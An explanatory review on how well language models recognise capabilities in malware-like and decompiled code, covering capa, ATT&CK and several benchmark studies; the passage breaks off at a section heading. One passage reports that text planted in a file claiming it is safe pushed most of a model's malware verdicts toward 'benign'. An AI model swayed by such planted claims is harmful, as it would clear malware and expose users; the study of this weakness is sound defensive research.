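# Whether language models can tell what malware-like code does, and what that says about the risk of cyber misuse

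## Malware, code capabilities and the forms in which code is read

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the person whose machine it runs on. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, while spyware copies private data and sends it away. Malware rarely comes with its source code, the text its programmers wrote, so understanding a suspicious file usually requires reverse engineering. This means working out from the file itself what the program does, and how, without its programmers' source code or documents.

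Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can partly explain what malware-like code does. For example, they can say in plain English that a piece of code opens files, contacts a server or starts another program. Security teams want this help because expert time is scarce. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that a detailed analysis of one program can take anywhere from hours to weeks, even for an analyst with years of experience. The same help might also serve attackers. The risk depends on what the models can do with such code and how much of an attack consists of understanding code.

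### What malware analysts ask

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies. One of them said he routinely checks whether a program creates a mutex (a marker that programs often use to stop a second copy from starting), drops or modifies files, changes the registry (the database in which Windows keeps its settings), or communicates with anything, and if so with which address and by which protocol. These checks show what the program does, rather than whether it is malicious. Eight of the analysts mainly aimed to extract potentially malicious behaviour, by recording what a sample did on the machine and the network and then working out which actions might be part of an attack.

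Definitions do not always put describing a program's behaviour before judging whether it is malicious. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) separates malware detection, which identifies software as potentially malicious, from malware analysis, which establishes its intent and capabilities. A later paper by Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, includes both in "analysis" and lists the judgement of maliciousness first. But an analyst has little basis for judging an unfamiliar file without knowing something about what it does. A verdict alone is also of limited use to the people who clean up afterwards, because they need to know which files changed and which servers the program contacted.

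Known malware can be identified without reading its code if the file's fingerprint is already on a blocklist. The one analyst in the interviews whose main objective was blocking needed only file fingerprints, network addresses and domain names.

### Capabilities

A capability of code is one thing that a program can do. In *capa*, a post for the security firm Mandiant, Ballenthin and Raabe (2020) treat a program as having a capability if the code for it is present, even though a given run may never reach that code.

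Four capabilities come up constantly: file access, network interaction, encryption and process creation (starting another program). An ordinary backup tool may use all four when it reads its owner's documents, starts a helper program to compress the copies, encrypts them and sends them to a server. A web browser has them too, since it saves downloads, exchanges data with servers, encrypts most of that traffic and commonly runs different tabs as separate processes. Ransomware also reads files, encrypts them and often contacts a server. It differs from these programs in who asked for the encryption, who holds the key and what happens to the originals, none of which appears in a list of capabilities.

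Measurements of running programs support the same conclusion. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) ran malicious and harmless Windows programs in an isolated machine and sorted the activity of both into the same five categories: processes, files, registry entries, network contacts and calls to Windows functions. In one of their classifiers, the most informative feature was the number of function calls, followed by the number of registry reads. Both groups showed the same kinds of activity, and the classifier relied heavily on the amounts to tell them apart. The differences in amount may partly reflect where the files came from, because all the malicious samples came from one collection and the harmless ones from four others.

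A combination of capabilities reveals more about a program than any single one. Ballenthin and Raabe work through an example from the textbook *Practical Malware Analysis*. The program makes sure that only one copy is running, opens a network connection to a fixed address, sends and receives data, compares what it receives with the words "sleep" and "exec", and starts a new process. Each step is unremarkable on its own, but together they make the program a backdoor, which lets somebody at a distance run software on the machine. Knowing this, an investigator can decide how to respond.

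### One function in four forms

How hard it is to find a program's capabilities depends heavily on the form in which its code is read. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) shows a harmless function in several forms. The function comes from an open-source project that handles RTP, a protocol for sending audio and video over a network, and it looks up the number that identifies the source of a stream.

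In source code, the function has a single working line. A comment above the function explains its purpose, the function's name abbreviates that purpose, and the input's declared type, "rtp_sock", marks it as an RTP socket. The line returns the socket's "ssrc" field if the socket exists and zero if it does not. A programmer who has never seen the project can guess what the function is for.

A compiler then translates the source into a binary, a program made of machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. All that remains of the function is a comparison of an address with zero and an instruction to fetch the few bytes a fixed distance beyond that address. The comment disappears at the start of compilation, as *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering variable names, notes. The same paper shows two differently written loops that compile to identical instructions. Because several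 source texts can produce the same binary, *SoK* (2026), a review of source code recovery, describes compilation as one-way and many-to-one. The binary does not show which of those texts the programmer wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, adds that loops and conditions turn into jumps, and that data structures may survive only as distances in memory. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster, for instance by copying one function's body into another, which makes the binary even harder to match to the source.

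A decompiler converts a binary back into text that resembles source code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. Its output keeps the RTP function's name but calls the input "param_1" and wrongly treats it as a plain number. The field "ssrc" becomes the value stored four bytes past "param_1", and the single line becomes a longer if-else statement. A reader can still follow the computation, but only the function's name connects it with audio or video.

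Even the function's name survives only because the compiler left a symbol table in the binary, which lists functions and their locations. Stripping deletes that table and any debugging information that links the instructions to the original source. *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on decompiling with language models, points out that the program runs without the table or the debugging information. After stripping, Ghidra labels the function "FUN_00100d30", a placeholder built from its address. The rest of the text is unchanged, but nothing in it now mentions sockets, streams or sources. An analyst may have to read hundreds of such functions in one binary.

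Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe source code as having an algorithmic channel, which determines what the processor does, and a natural language channel of names, comments and layout, which explains the code's purpose to people. Compilation keeps the algorithmic channel but destroys most of the natural language channel, and stripping removes nearly all that remains of it. Vendors of commercial software routinely strip their products to save space and protect their designs, so stripping is not a sign that a program is malicious.

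Researchers have given language models code at each of these levels. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers and 18 open-source projects on language models in reverse engineering, and treats decompiled code as the practical middle ground. Decompiled code is easier to follow than assembly (machine instructions written as short symbolic lines) and can come from a real binary, but it has wrong types and meaningless variable names. Human analysts seem to share this view, since decompilers were very popular among the 21 professionals Botacin (2024) surveyed.

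Everything described so far happens to ordinary software, but malware authors may also disguise their code deliberately. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing what it does. Packing wraps a program in a compressed or encrypted shell that opens only when the program runs, so the file on disk shows little besides the shell.

### Studying a program at rest and in motion

Static analysis means studying a program without running it. It ranges from listing the readable text in a file to spending weeks on decompiled code. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a contained environment, or sandbox, and recording what happens. As Andam and colleagues put it, an analyst using static methods can only infer a program's behaviour, but can observe it in a sandbox.

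Watching a program run also has limits, because a run shows only the parts of the code that it reaches. Ballenthin and Raabe's backdoor acts on orders from a server, so its most telling behaviour never occurs in a sandbox without a connection to that server. Other samples need a certain time to pass or a particular event to happen. *Using Static and Dynamic Malware features to perform Malware Ascription* (2021) gives this limit as a reason for combining static and dynamic analysis. Of the 6,835 malicious programs that Andam and colleagues collected, only 1,793 produced enough activity in the sandbox to be worth analysing, compared with 723 of 1,212 harmless programs. All 200 samples of one malware family, Phorpiex, quit within seconds after a brief check of their surroundings.

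Static analysis covers code that a run would miss, but packing can hide that code, and reading it is slow. Raff and colleagues explain that even turning bytes into instructions involves guesswork, because binaries mix data with code, and a tool that misreads one byte may misread the instructions after it. Most of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed therefore began with a sandbox run or light static analysis, and some later read the code closely. They were more likely to need both for more complex samples.

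### capa and ATT&CK

Much of an analyst's early work is recognising familiar patterns, and some of that is easy to automate. Mandiant's open-source tool *capa* lists a program's capabilities by matching the program against rules. According to its project page, *capa* has more than 890 built-in rules, all written by experienced reverse engineers.

The tool first extracts features from the binary (calls to operating system functions, constant numbers and pieces of text), then checks which rules those features satisfy. Ballenthin and Raabe's example is the rule "create TCP socket", TCP being the protocol beneath most web traffic. The rule requires the numbers 6, 1 and 2, which are the codes for TCP, for a stream of data and for internet addressing, together with a call to either of two Windows functions that open sockets. All of these must occur within one basic block, a short run of instructions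 that the processor executes straight through. This restriction matters because small numbers such as 1 and 2 occur everywhere in a program and are evidence of a socket only when they appear right next to the call.

Rules can also build on other rules. The documentation in the *capa* code repository shows a rule for running a system command and capturing its output that relies on separate rules for creating a process and for creating a channel between programs. In the documentation's sample run, the tool lists many capabilities of a file, including reading and writing files, connecting to a web server and creating processes. From the whole list the developers, rather than the tool, infer that the file could be a persistent backdoor, and they suggest running it in a sandbox next. A browser that opened its connections in the usual way would also match "create TCP socket". With packed files,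 capa prints a warning that its static results may be misleading or incomplete.

Many capa rules carry a label from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, has maintained since 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique as the "how", such as copying stored credentials out of the system. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is a particular implementation seen in use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

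The ATT&CK catalogue draws mainly on public reports of real intrusions, but some of the behaviours it lists are also common in legitimate software. For example, "Query Registry" is a listed technique, and ordinary Windows programs read the registry all the time. An ATT&CK label on a piece of code is therefore best read as a standard name for a behaviour. Researchers use both capa and ATT&CK in this way. *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022), an early test of one model, took some of the capabilities in its questions from capa's rules and modelled others on ATT&CK.

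### Why a language model might recognise behaviour

capa finds what somebody has written a rule for. A language model has no such list, and the case for expecting anything from it rests on its training data. Public code comes with explanations attached, in the form of names, comments and documentation, so a model trained on a great deal of it has processed many functions that open a network connection alongside words for what they do. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a model might then make an educated guess about unfamiliar code whose structure resembles its training data. Some clues also outlast stripping. In their stripped example the program's own function names are gone, but its calls to standard functions, for opening a directory or receiving network data, are still there by name. capa's rules lean on the same kind of evidence.

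A model might mostly be reading the names in code, which an author can choose freely or remove. Pearce and colleagues tested this using a relative of Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time. This model turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, with similar pieces getting similar lists. The researchers compared 279 functions from "ls", a standard tool for listing files, with decompiled versions of the same functions. With names present, a function was generally much closer to its own decompiled version than to any other. With the names stripped out, the match was much weaker but still visible, so it did not depend on names alone. The test is weaker evidence of whether a model can state what code does, and "ls" is so widely published that it may well have been in the model's training data.

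### Measuring accuracy

Recall is the share of malicious samples that a system catches, and specificity is the share of harmless samples that it clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. Andam and colleagues' test set had 269 malicious programs and 109 harmless ones, and the table compares their classifier with a hypothetical system that flags every file.

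| | Malicious caught (of 269) | Harmless cleared (of 109) | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andam and colleagues' classifier | 264 | 93 | 98.1% | 85.3% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Flag every file | 269 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 71.2% |

The imaginary system has perfect recall and a plain accuracy above 70 per cent without examining anything. Its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as random guessing would achieve on average.

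Specificity matters even more outside the lab, where most files are harmless. Suppose 100 files in 10,000 are malicious. At the rates in the table, the real classifier would catch about 98 of them and raise about 1,450 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in sixteen would be correct. The same measures can be used for a single capability, with "contacts a network" in place of "malicious".

### Five abilities

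"Understanding malware" involves at least five abilities, though people often speak of it as one. A model's success at one of them is weak evidence that it has another.

Naming a capability is the simplest of the three tasks. The model states, for example, that a function opens a network connection, and capa produces the same kind of finding. Explaining a sample means combining many such findings into an account of how the whole program works, as Ballenthin and Raabe did when they recognised a backdoor in a few ordinary steps. Giving a verdict means judging the sample benign, suspicious or malicious, and Raff and colleagues note that even skilled experts may disagree about the right label. The verdict and the explanation can come from different systems. In Andam and colleagues' tool, a statistical classifier decides whether the program is malicious, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,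 then describes its behaviour for an analyst.

Reading disguised code means doing any of these things after stripping, obfuscation or packing has removed the easy clues. The remaining ability, helping someone to act, goes beyond reading. Chikofsky and Cross's classic definition of reverse engineering, which Pearce and colleagues quote, covers examination but excludes construction, change and replication. Building or altering malware requires some of what that definition excludes. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to test for uplift, which means that a model makes someone better at this work than the other means they have.

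## Can a model name a single capability in a piece of code?

In February 2022, Pearce and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this ability. They questioned code-davinci-001, a version of Codex that OpenAI had not trained to summarise code. They chose it mainly because it could take in 4,098 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, enough for a short program and a question about it.

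### A server that deletes files

The researchers began with an informal test on a program of their own. The program waits for a network connection, receives the name of a folder and deletes the files in it, so it could be a component of ransomware. When given the original source code and asked its purpose, the model correctly answered that it was a server that could delete files. The researchers then replaced the names defined in the program, its address and port number with random ones. The model still answered that the program removed files and could describe the messages that the server expects.

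Next they compiled the program, decompiled it with Ghidra, and asked the model for the purpose of this version. Its answer was: "To create a backdoor on the victim's machine." The researchers marked this wrong. The answer has some basis, because the program does accept remote commands, but those commands only delete files and quit, and nothing in the code mentions a victim. The answer was a guess about an attack rather than a description of the code. When the researchers asked in another way which commands the server accepts, the model's answer also included one for running a file, which a real backdoor might well have but this program lacks.

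The model still answered "backdoor" after the researchers stripped the function names. But when they asked whether any function in the stripped code deleted files, it answered yes and identified the correct function.

Something similar happened with a PID controller, an algorithm that industrial machines use to hold a quantity such as temperature near a target. Given the stripped version, the model described the code as computing the sine of an angle. In a true/false test, it answered "true" to the statement that the code implemented a PID controller and "false" to the opposite statement. True/false questions are easier to answer because they supply the candidate answer. They are also much easier to grade than free text, so the researchers built their main test from them.

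### The quiz

The test programs came in three groups:

- **Security snippets.** The researchers wrote eight short programs, including the file-deleting server, a program that receives a file over a network, one that encrypts text with the simple XOR operation, and small_ls, which lists the contents of a folder.
- **Industrial algorithms.** Six programs included two PID controllers, two filters for smoothing signals and a checksum calculation.
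- **Real Linux malware.** Five programs came from vx-underground, a public archive of malware source code. They included a backdoor for old versions of the Apache web server and an infector that modifies other programs. The researchers took only samples that consisted of a single C file and compiled without trouble.

The questions covered 27 capabilities. Nine concerned security and were inspired by ATT&CK, such as deleting files, encrypting, or interacting with a network. Nine concerned industrial algorithms, and nine, such as starting a TCP server or creating a process, came from capa's rules. For each capability, the model had to judge two statements separately, one that the code had the capability and one that it did not. The answer key combined the researchers' reading of each program with capa's output.

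The code appeared in up to five forms: the original source, the source with random names and values, and three decompiled versions. The decompiled versions came from a binary with full debugging information, one that kept only function names, and a stripped binary.

### Why half right is chance level

Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a model that always answers "true" or always answers "false" scores exactly 50 per cent without reading the code. Random guessing scores the same on average.

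The folder-listing program small_ls neither uses a network nor encrypts anything. Given its original source code, the model correctly rejected the statement that the program interacted with a network 10 times out of 10, and correctly accepted the opposite statement 9 times out of 10. It also rejected the statement that the program encrypted data 10 times out of 10, but accepted the opposite statement only 3 times. Because the model mostly answered "false" to both encryption statements, its perfect score on the first was poor evidence that it had detected the absence of encryption.

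The four experiments gave these results:

| Experiment | Questions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the model's settings | 51,840 | 28,630 | 55.23% |
| Main true/false quiz | 50,400 | 25,048 | 49.70% |
| Real malware, checked against capa | 4,320 | 2,036 | 47.13% |
| Rising randomisation of names | 29,700 | 17,040 | 57.37% |
| Total | 136,260 | 72,754 | 53.39% |

The total, which Pearce and colleagues call a narrow majority, combines quite different things. In the tuning experiment, the researchers used one PID controller and tried every combination of two settings that control how random the model's answers are, including bad combinations. Accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the names.

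The last experiment used 110 copies of the file-deleting server and 110 of a PID controller. The probability that any given name or value was randomised rose from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Some questions were open, such as which variable holds the folder's name, and guessing would score far below 50 per cent on those. Answers to the open questions got worse as randomisation increased, especially answers about the program's purpose, while the true/false answers showed no clear trend. The two experiments that asked only true/false questions about a wide range of programs are the ones to compare with chance, and in both the model scored slightly below 50 per cent.

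### Consistent mistakes

A model can score near 50 per cent by guessing throughout, or by recognising some capabilities and consistently getting others wrong. The detailed counts include both recognition and consistent mistakes. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten, first for the positive statement and then for the negative one. None of these programs uses a network, and only the XOR program encrypts.

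| Program and form | Interacts with a network | Implements encryption |
|---|---|---|
| small_ls, original source | 10 and 9 | 10 and 3 |
| small_ls, stripped | 7 and 8 | 6 and 4 |
| XOR encryption, stripped | 7 and 9 | 10 and 7 |
| Signal filter (IIR), stripped | 9 and 9 | 0 and 2 |

The model correctly answered that the stripped XOR program encrypts data, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize encryption, because it gave the same answer about the stripped signal filter, which only does arithmetic on a stream of numbers. It always accepted the statement that the filter encrypts data, and it rejected the opposite statement 8 times out of 10, compared with 7 for the XOR program. It answered correctly about the network for both programs.

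One likely reason is that the names of standard network functions survive stripping, so if none of them appears, the program probably has no network capability. The XOR program encrypts with ordinary arithmetic, which has no such label. Even on network code, though, the model did worse after decompilation. For the program that receives a file over a network, it scored 9 and 9 on the original source but 9 and 1 on a decompiled version, because it now accepted both statements.

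### Null error and the Matthews correlation

Most capabilities are absent from most of the programs, so accuracy on a single question is hard to interpret. Pearce and colleagues therefore report the null error, which is the error rate from always giving the more common answer. Two of the 14 security and industrial programs delete files. With ten answers per program, "this code deletes files" is true in 20 cases out of 140, so always answering "false" gives a null error of 14.3 per cent. A model has to make fewer errors than that for its accuracy to be impressive.

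They also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes: correct "true" answers (TP), correct "false" answers (TN), wrong "true" answers (FP) and wrong "false" answers (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth and −1 for answers that are always wrong. A model might detect deletion in 10 of the 20 true cases and wrongly report it in 12 of the other 120. It would make 22 errors, more than the person who always says "false", but its coefficient would be about 0.38 because its "true" answers are right more often than chance. Always answering "false" makes the formula divide by zero, and the score is then set to 0 by convention.

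By these measures, the model was relatively good at telling whether a program interacted with a network, but it did no better than chance on some of the filter questions. On the real malware, it could identify simpler capabilities, such as handling files and acting as a server, but it was worse at telling which way data moved between client and server.

### What the 2022 test left open

The answer key may have contained errors. One program combines the file receiver with code for MD5, a standard method of computing a file's fingerprint. The model scored 10 and 10 on a program that only computes MD5, but 0 and 1 on the combined program. It gave nearly the same answer every time on the combined program, and that answer was wrong according to the key. Either the model missed the MD5 code in the longer program, or the key was mistaken. For the malware, the key came from capa, so the model lost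 marks whenever it correctly named something that capa had missed.

The related model that matched functions from "ls" with their decompiled versions had learned from functions paired with comments describing them. Its training placed each function close to its own comment and far from the others, so the similarity it measured could reflect what code is for as well as how it looks. But the researchers had to assume that Codex represented code in the same way.

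All the test programs were short and written in C, and the model saw each one whole. The quiz did not test whether the model could find the relevant function among hundreds, as an analyst has to. It also had no human participants, so it could not show whether the answers would have saved an analyst any time. The researchers concluded that such models were promising but not ready for reverse engineering without further training.

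### Labelling functions with ATT&CK techniques

Later models do far better than chance on a harder version of the task. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell if a given function in a stripped malware binary carries out a given ATT&CK technique. They collected the leaked source code of 18 Windows and Linux malware projects. Two of the researchers independently labelled the functions in the source, where names and comments make the purpose clearer, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their labels made a more reliable answer key than capa alone could provide. The team then compiled and stripped the projects and gave the model only the decompiled functions.

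The main test paired 181 functions with 14 techniques, for 2,534 yes/no decisions. Only 140 of the correct answers were "yes", so a system that always answered "no" would be right 94.5 per cent of the time without identifying any techniques. Xuan and colleagues therefore report recall together with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Answering "yes" at random would give a precision of about 5.5 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, reached 72.28 per cent precision and 68.45 per cent recall with a plain prompt.

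The researchers then built an agent around the same model. It first gives each function a descriptive name and a short summary, starting with the functions that call no others, so that it can use their summaries when it names the functions that call them. To decide whether a function uses a technique, the agent can fetch the functions that call it or that it calls. It also follows a checklist for that technique, which a model wrote in advance from the ATT&CK catalogue and which includes features that distinguish the technique from similar ones. Precision rose to 93.25 per cent and recall to 93.81 per cent. The gain varied widely between techniques, as a selection of them shows.

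| Technique | Plain prompt: precision and recall | Agent: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Modify Registry | 100% and 70% | 100% and 100% |
| Process Discovery | 100% and 66.7% | 100% and 93.3% |
| Indicator Removal (deleting traces) | 46.2% and 60% | 100% and 70% |
| Masquerading (posing as something legitimate) | 38.5% and 41.7% | 90.9% and 83.3% |
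| Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (sending out stolen data over the attacker's control connection) | 33.3% and 16.7% | 100% and 66.7% |

Each technique has only ten positive examples on average, so a single function can move its recall by about ten percentage points, but the order still makes sense. A program that changes the registry calls Windows functions made for doing so, and Process Discovery applies whenever code lists the running processes, whatever the reason. Other labels depend on what the code is for. Data Staged, for example, means gathering data in order to send it out. One function took cookies from a browser and saved them in a file, and the model did not label this as staging because nothing in that function sent the file anywhere. This was reasonable given the function alone, since the evidence of staging was in another part of the program.

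Naming too many techniques can be as much of a problem as naming too few. One function removes the hooks that security software places in Windows libraries to monitor other programs. When asked to list the techniques in this function, the model correctly named "Impair Defenses" but added four wrong ones. One of these was "Indicator Removal", which means destroying evidence. The model made the same mistake when the researchers gave it the definition and asked for a yes or no. It had understood what the code did, but chose the wrong label because removing hooks and destroying evidence both involve removing something.

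The researchers tested what each part of the agent contributed by removing it. Without the ability to fetch other functions, recall fell to 74.30 per cent, mostly because the agent missed behaviour spread over several functions. Without the checklists, precision fell to 77.83 per cent. Results also depended on the model. The same agent reached 89.50 per cent precision and 77.90 per cent recall with GPT-4.1, and 76.40 and 74.5 per cent with GPT-4o. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures probably underestimate what current models can do. However, the test projects are public, and some of their source code may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised the scores.

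To reduce that problem, Xuan and colleagues included two malware families that appeared after the models' training ended. The agent found six of the seven techniques that expert reports documented in them. It reported 95 techniques across eight real binaries, and the researchers confirmed 83 of them. Nobody knows how many techniques it missed in the six binaries without a detailed report.

### Rules written by models

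A model can also help name capabilities without reading the program. In *Supplier-Independent Capability Verification of Software and Firmware with AI-Driven ATT&CK Mapping*, Petingola, Ding and colleagues used language models to write rules for capa. One agent collects evidence about a technique from sandbox reports and public documentation, and describes the traces the technique should leave in a binary. Another turns the description into a rule and corrects it until capa accepts the syntax. After that, capa matches the rules quickly, and an analyst can see exactly why a rule matched.

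GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini each produced 262 valid rules, one for each technique or sub-technique, whereas capa's handwritten rules cover 148. Coverage doesn't measure accuracy, and the researchers had no complete answer key for the 878 binaries in their test, so they measured agreement with the handwritten rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer rules, 233, but they agreed best, with a precision of 58 per cent and a recall of 57 per cent. GPT-5's precision was 45 per cent and its recall 33 per cent. Against techniques that a sandbox had observed, recall was between 15 and 19 per cent for all four models. The handwritten rules' recall was only 13 per cent on a similar comparison, so much of the shortfall must come from the difference between what a program contains and what it does during one run.

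The easy and hard techniques resemble those in the function test. The Gemini rules matched the reference labels perfectly for querying the registry (139 occurrences) and shutting down the computer (98 occurrences). Nineteen techniques, including masquerading, had no correct matches. Those techniques were also rare in the collection, so their scores are less certain.

Petingola and colleagues also hid SUNBURST, the backdoor from the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in a legitimate automotive program. They looked for ten kinds of behaviour. The handwritten rules detected one, each model's rules detected three, and the models' rules together detected nine. SUNBURST had been public for years and the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, although the researchers treat this as a test on an unknown threat. They don't report scanning the automotive program without the backdoor, so some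 of the matches may have come from the program's ordinary functions.

Agreement with outside evidence is higher when current models read the code and report capabilities themselves. In *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a comparison of models on malware triage, an automated judge found agreement in 75 to 96 per cent of malware cases.

### Asking the same thing in other words

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) is a modern counterpart to the paired questions of 2022. It tested a new kind of model that reads a description and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. The researchers asked 32 yes/no questions about each Windows program, for example whether it writes code into another running process and makes that process run it. They worded each question three ways, in plain language, in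 ATT&CK's terms and in capa's. The vocabulary made almost no difference to how well the combined answers separated malware from harmless files.

These models had an easier job than Codex. They read a summary that already listed capa's findings, and only some of them also saw decompiled functions. A correct answer may therefore mean only that the model found the capability in the list. The study used the 32 answers as inputs to a malware detector and scored the detector, so the results do not show how accurate the models were on each behaviour.

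The researchers tested whether the models invented things by asking about functions, pieces of text and capabilities that were missing from the summary. CLM-8B, the model they studied most closely, never affirmed a missing capability, but it affirmed 17 per cent of missing function names when the researchers picked these at random. It confirmed 95 per cent of the items present. Codex had often said that stripped programs contained encryption when they did not, but it had to work out from the code whether encryption was there.

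Basciano and colleagues also asked each model whether a program was malware and then whether it was benign. A model that always said "yes" would contradict itself on every file. CLM-8B changed its verdict on only 1.31 per cent of files, while the worst of the ten models in this test changed it on 61.88 per cent. But paraphrasing the malware question changed 26 per cent of CLM-8B's verdicts, and paraphrasing the 32 behaviour questions changed 23 per cent of the decisions based on them. Pearce and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to wording in 2022, when rewording a question about the file-deleting server turned a wrong answer into a nearly correct one.

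Narrow questions did have the advantage of being harder to manipulate. The researchers added text, such as a claim that the file was safe, to the summaries of malware files. An attacker could do the same by planting the text in the program. The added text moved 70.50 per cent of CLM-8B's malware verdicts towards "benign", but only 11.05 per cent of its answers about particular behaviours. A claim that a program is safe is directly relevant to whether it is malware, but barely relevant to whether it writes code into another process.

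## Can a model explain what a whole suspicious sample does?

capa could report that two programs can both exchange data with a server, write files and start other programs, even though they do different things. One might download a file, save it and run it, which is how both software updaters and droppers (programs that put malware on a machine) install things. The other might start a tool that lists the machine's user accounts, save the list in a file and send the file to the server, gathering information for a help desk or an attacker.

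Unlike that list, an explanation covers which parts of the program matter, how they work together and what they achieve. Researchers have tested models on records of sandbox runs and on the code itself.

### Questions about a sandbox report

For *CyberSOCEval* (2025), Deason, Bali and colleagues at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran public Windows malware in CrowdStrike's sandbox and gave each model the resulting report with a multiple-choice question. The samples included ransomware, password stealers, a remote-control tool called Remcos, and programs that disable or evade security software.

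The model reads a long, structured sandbox report instead of the program's code. The report lists the processes that ran, the files they left and the servers they contacted. It also includes the sandbox's classifications, such as ATT&CK techniques. Even a shortened version kept the fields for the malware family and the verdict. Much of the naming is therefore already done, and the model mainly has to interpret the report.

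Meta's Llama 3.2 90B drafted the 609 questions, and security experts checked and edited every one. Some questions may require little information from the report. For example, one in the paper is about which Windows function best indicates process injection (running code inside another program), and a model could answer it from general knowledge of Windows malware.

A question may have several right options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. About 39 per cent of the questions have a single right option. Someone who always picked one of the nine options at random would score 0.39 × 1/9, or about 4.3 per cent. Someone who chose at random both how many options to pick and which ones would score about 0.63 per cent.

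| Date of result | System | Questions | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek | 609 | about 15–28% |
| October 2026 | Qwen, without security training | 478 | 20.3% |
| October 2026 | CT0, fast mode | 478 | 17.2% |
| October 2026 | CT0, slower mode | 478 | 20.7% |
| October 2026 | CT0, slower mode with limited thinking first | 478 | 25.7% |

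The later scores come from *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work and kept 478 of the questions for testing. None exceeds the best score of 2025. But neither CT0 nor Qwen is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the table does not show how well the strongest models would do. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives no malware scores because the reports were too long for its models, which had trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time, while a full question can take 128,000.

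The models did much better than chance, but the strict headline score makes it hard to tell how badly they misread the reports. If the right options are A, B and C, a model that picks A, B and D gets no credit, even though it understood part of what happened. Deason and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard score, which divides the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct answer by the number in either. In this example, it would be 2/4, or 0.5.

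Models that reason at length before answering did not have the large lead over other models that they had in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them to reason about security. Shortening the reports had no statistically significant effect, which suggests that length was not the main obstacle. CT0's results are consistent with this, since selecting half of the report's fields before answering gave 20.1 per cent.

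### Finding the functions that matter

When given code, a model first has to find the relevant part. *On Benchmarking Code LLMs for Android Malware Analysis* (He, She and colleagues, April 2025) tested this on 118 malicious Android apps containing more than 7.5 million functions. In its framework, CAMA, a model gives each decompiled function a summary, a clearer name and a score from 0 to 10 for how malicious it looks. The model then describes the whole app from its notes on the highest-scoring functions. The four models tested, CodeT5, PLBART, CodeLlama and StarChat, were small, open and already dated. CodeLlama could take in only about 4,000 tokens of notes.

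Nobody had labelled the malicious functions, so the researchers relied on indirect measures. To measure consistency, they asked a model to score each function twice, once from its code and once from the model's own description of it. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of scores had identical patterns, StarChat reached 0.813 and CodeLlama 0.381, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong both times.

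The second measure, fidelity, tests whether the functions a model ranks highest contain the evidence for the app's malware category. A separate classifier predicts that category from all the function descriptions, with confidence p. The researchers then remove the highest-ranked functions and record the new confidence, p′.

Fidelity = (p − p′) / p

If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, fidelity is 0.33. The third measure, relevance, is the word overlap between the model's description of the app and a reference text. The researchers then renamed the functions as the model had suggested and repeated the test.

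| Model and names | Fidelity, top 2 removed | Fidelity, top 5 removed | Fidelity, top 8 removed | Relevance (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, original names | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.113 | 0.247 |
| CodeLlama, its own names | 0.485 | 0.451 | 0.440 | 0.219 |
| StarChat, original names | 0.111 | 0.254 | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| StarChat, its own names | 0.298 | 0.351 | 0.726 | 0.246 |

METEOR is an overlap score that also counts synonyms as matches. Renaming raised fidelity in every case, so better names may help a model pick out important functions, but the descriptions of the apps did not improve. He and colleagues point out that renaming pushed more maliciousness scores towards the middle of the scale, which made the top functions less distinctive. The classifier also uses the model's names and summaries, so more distinctive wording could raise fidelity even if the model were no better at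 finding malicious code. With the original names, results varied so much between apps that the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

Relevance has another weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the reference descriptions. A high score means that a description resembles GPT-4's, including any mistakes in it.

### From functions to a report

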